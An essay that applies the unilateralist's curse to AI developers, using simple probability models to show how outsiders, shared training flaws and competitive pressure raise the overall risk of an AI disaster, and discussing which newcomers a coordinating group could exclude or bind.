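Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, the most optimistic person's judgement determines whether the step is taken.

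In the model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action and act if their estimate is positive. The action is actually harmful, but every estimate contains a random error. If each person has probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for the ten developers who might publish dangerous weights.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16 percent, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten, even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased. A well-meaning AI developer could likewise release a dangerous model because its safety tests happened to look better than everyone else's.

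Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence, hold a vote, or follow existing laws. But a vote requires finding everyone who could act, and if everyone follows national laws, the most permissive country decides. In 1974 American microbiologists, who had far less money at stake than AI developers do, did agree to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 to write guidelines.

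One remedy works even if the people involved can't communicate. Each can demand stronger evidence before acting, because whoever goes ahead is probably the one who most overestimates the benefits. This requires only a rough idea of how many others could act. A newcomer could do it without the group knowing it exists, but would have to understand the problem and care about the common good.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that some mavericks are useful. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A group that could stop every outsider might stop somebody like Ellsberg, or an AI developer whose method is safer than the group's. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks who did harm less well than those who turned out to be right.

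The same formula gives a rough idea of how much outsiders could add to the risk from AI. If six members each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5.9 percent.

Now add ten outsiders that take less care, each with a 5 percent chance:

1 − (0.99^6 × 0.95^10) ≈ 44 percent

If the members then eliminated their own risk, the total would fall only to 40 percent. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

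| Assumption | Members only | Members and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Ten outsiders at 5 percent each, independent | 5.9% | 43.6% |
| Five outsiders at 5 percent each, independent | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Ten less capable outsiders at 0.5 percent each, independent | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Ten outsiders at 5 percent each, one shared flaw | 5.3% | 19.2% |
| Ten outsiders at 5 percent each, complete overlap | 1% | 5% |

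Developers might share a flaw because they all copy the same training method. In this version, the method has a 20 percent chance of being flawed. If it is, each member has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and each outsider has a 25 percent chance. Otherwise, nobody causes one. Each developer's own risk is the same as before, but the total risk is lower because the disasters tend to happen together. With complete overlap, a less risky developer causes a disaster only when the riskier ones do too, so the total risk equals the highest individual risk.

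Less capable outsiders add much less to the total, which helps the group if its members stay well ahead and older models are fairly harmless. A group should try to exclude or bind newcomers even if it will miss some, because dealing with five of the ten in the table cuts the total from 44 to 27 percent.

Outsiders can also change how members behave. At Puerto Peñasco in Mexico, a cooperative of divers helped set up marine reserves to protect shellfish. Divers from elsewhere began to poach there, and then local people broke the rules too. If competition from outsiders led each of the six AI developers to accept a 3 percent risk of disaster instead of 1 percent, the members alone would have a 17 percent chance of causing one.

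Any one developer can also block an agreement that needs everyone's consent. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 53 percent with six developers and 19 percent with 16.

### Which newcomers the argument covers

The argument that a group can't exclude or bind unforeseen newcomers is strongest for a secret state programme. The group may not know that the programme exists and has no authority over it, and the programme can probably get elsewhere anything the group sells it. The argument is also strong for people who run or modify downloaded models, because the group can't find most of them and has nothing left to withhold.

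A foreign company with its own chips is usually easier to identify, as Moonshot was, but identifying it doesn't give the group any power over it. If the company relies on smuggled chips or on distilling the members' models, the members and their governments can slow it down. But they can't make it follow the group's safety rules unless it wants something from them or its own government requires it to.

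The argument doesn't show that a group would fail to exclude or bind a domestic start-up that raises billions of dollars in public and rents its chips from a member. Such a start-up is easy to notice and depends on that member's cooperation, though antitrust law limits how the members may exclude or bind it. A domestic company that already owns its chips, as Amazon did before it released Ergo, could surprise the group, but a government could bind it from then on with a law that covered its model. A small domestic company that distils an excellent model could escape both the group and the law, because it may need few chips and fall below every threshold.
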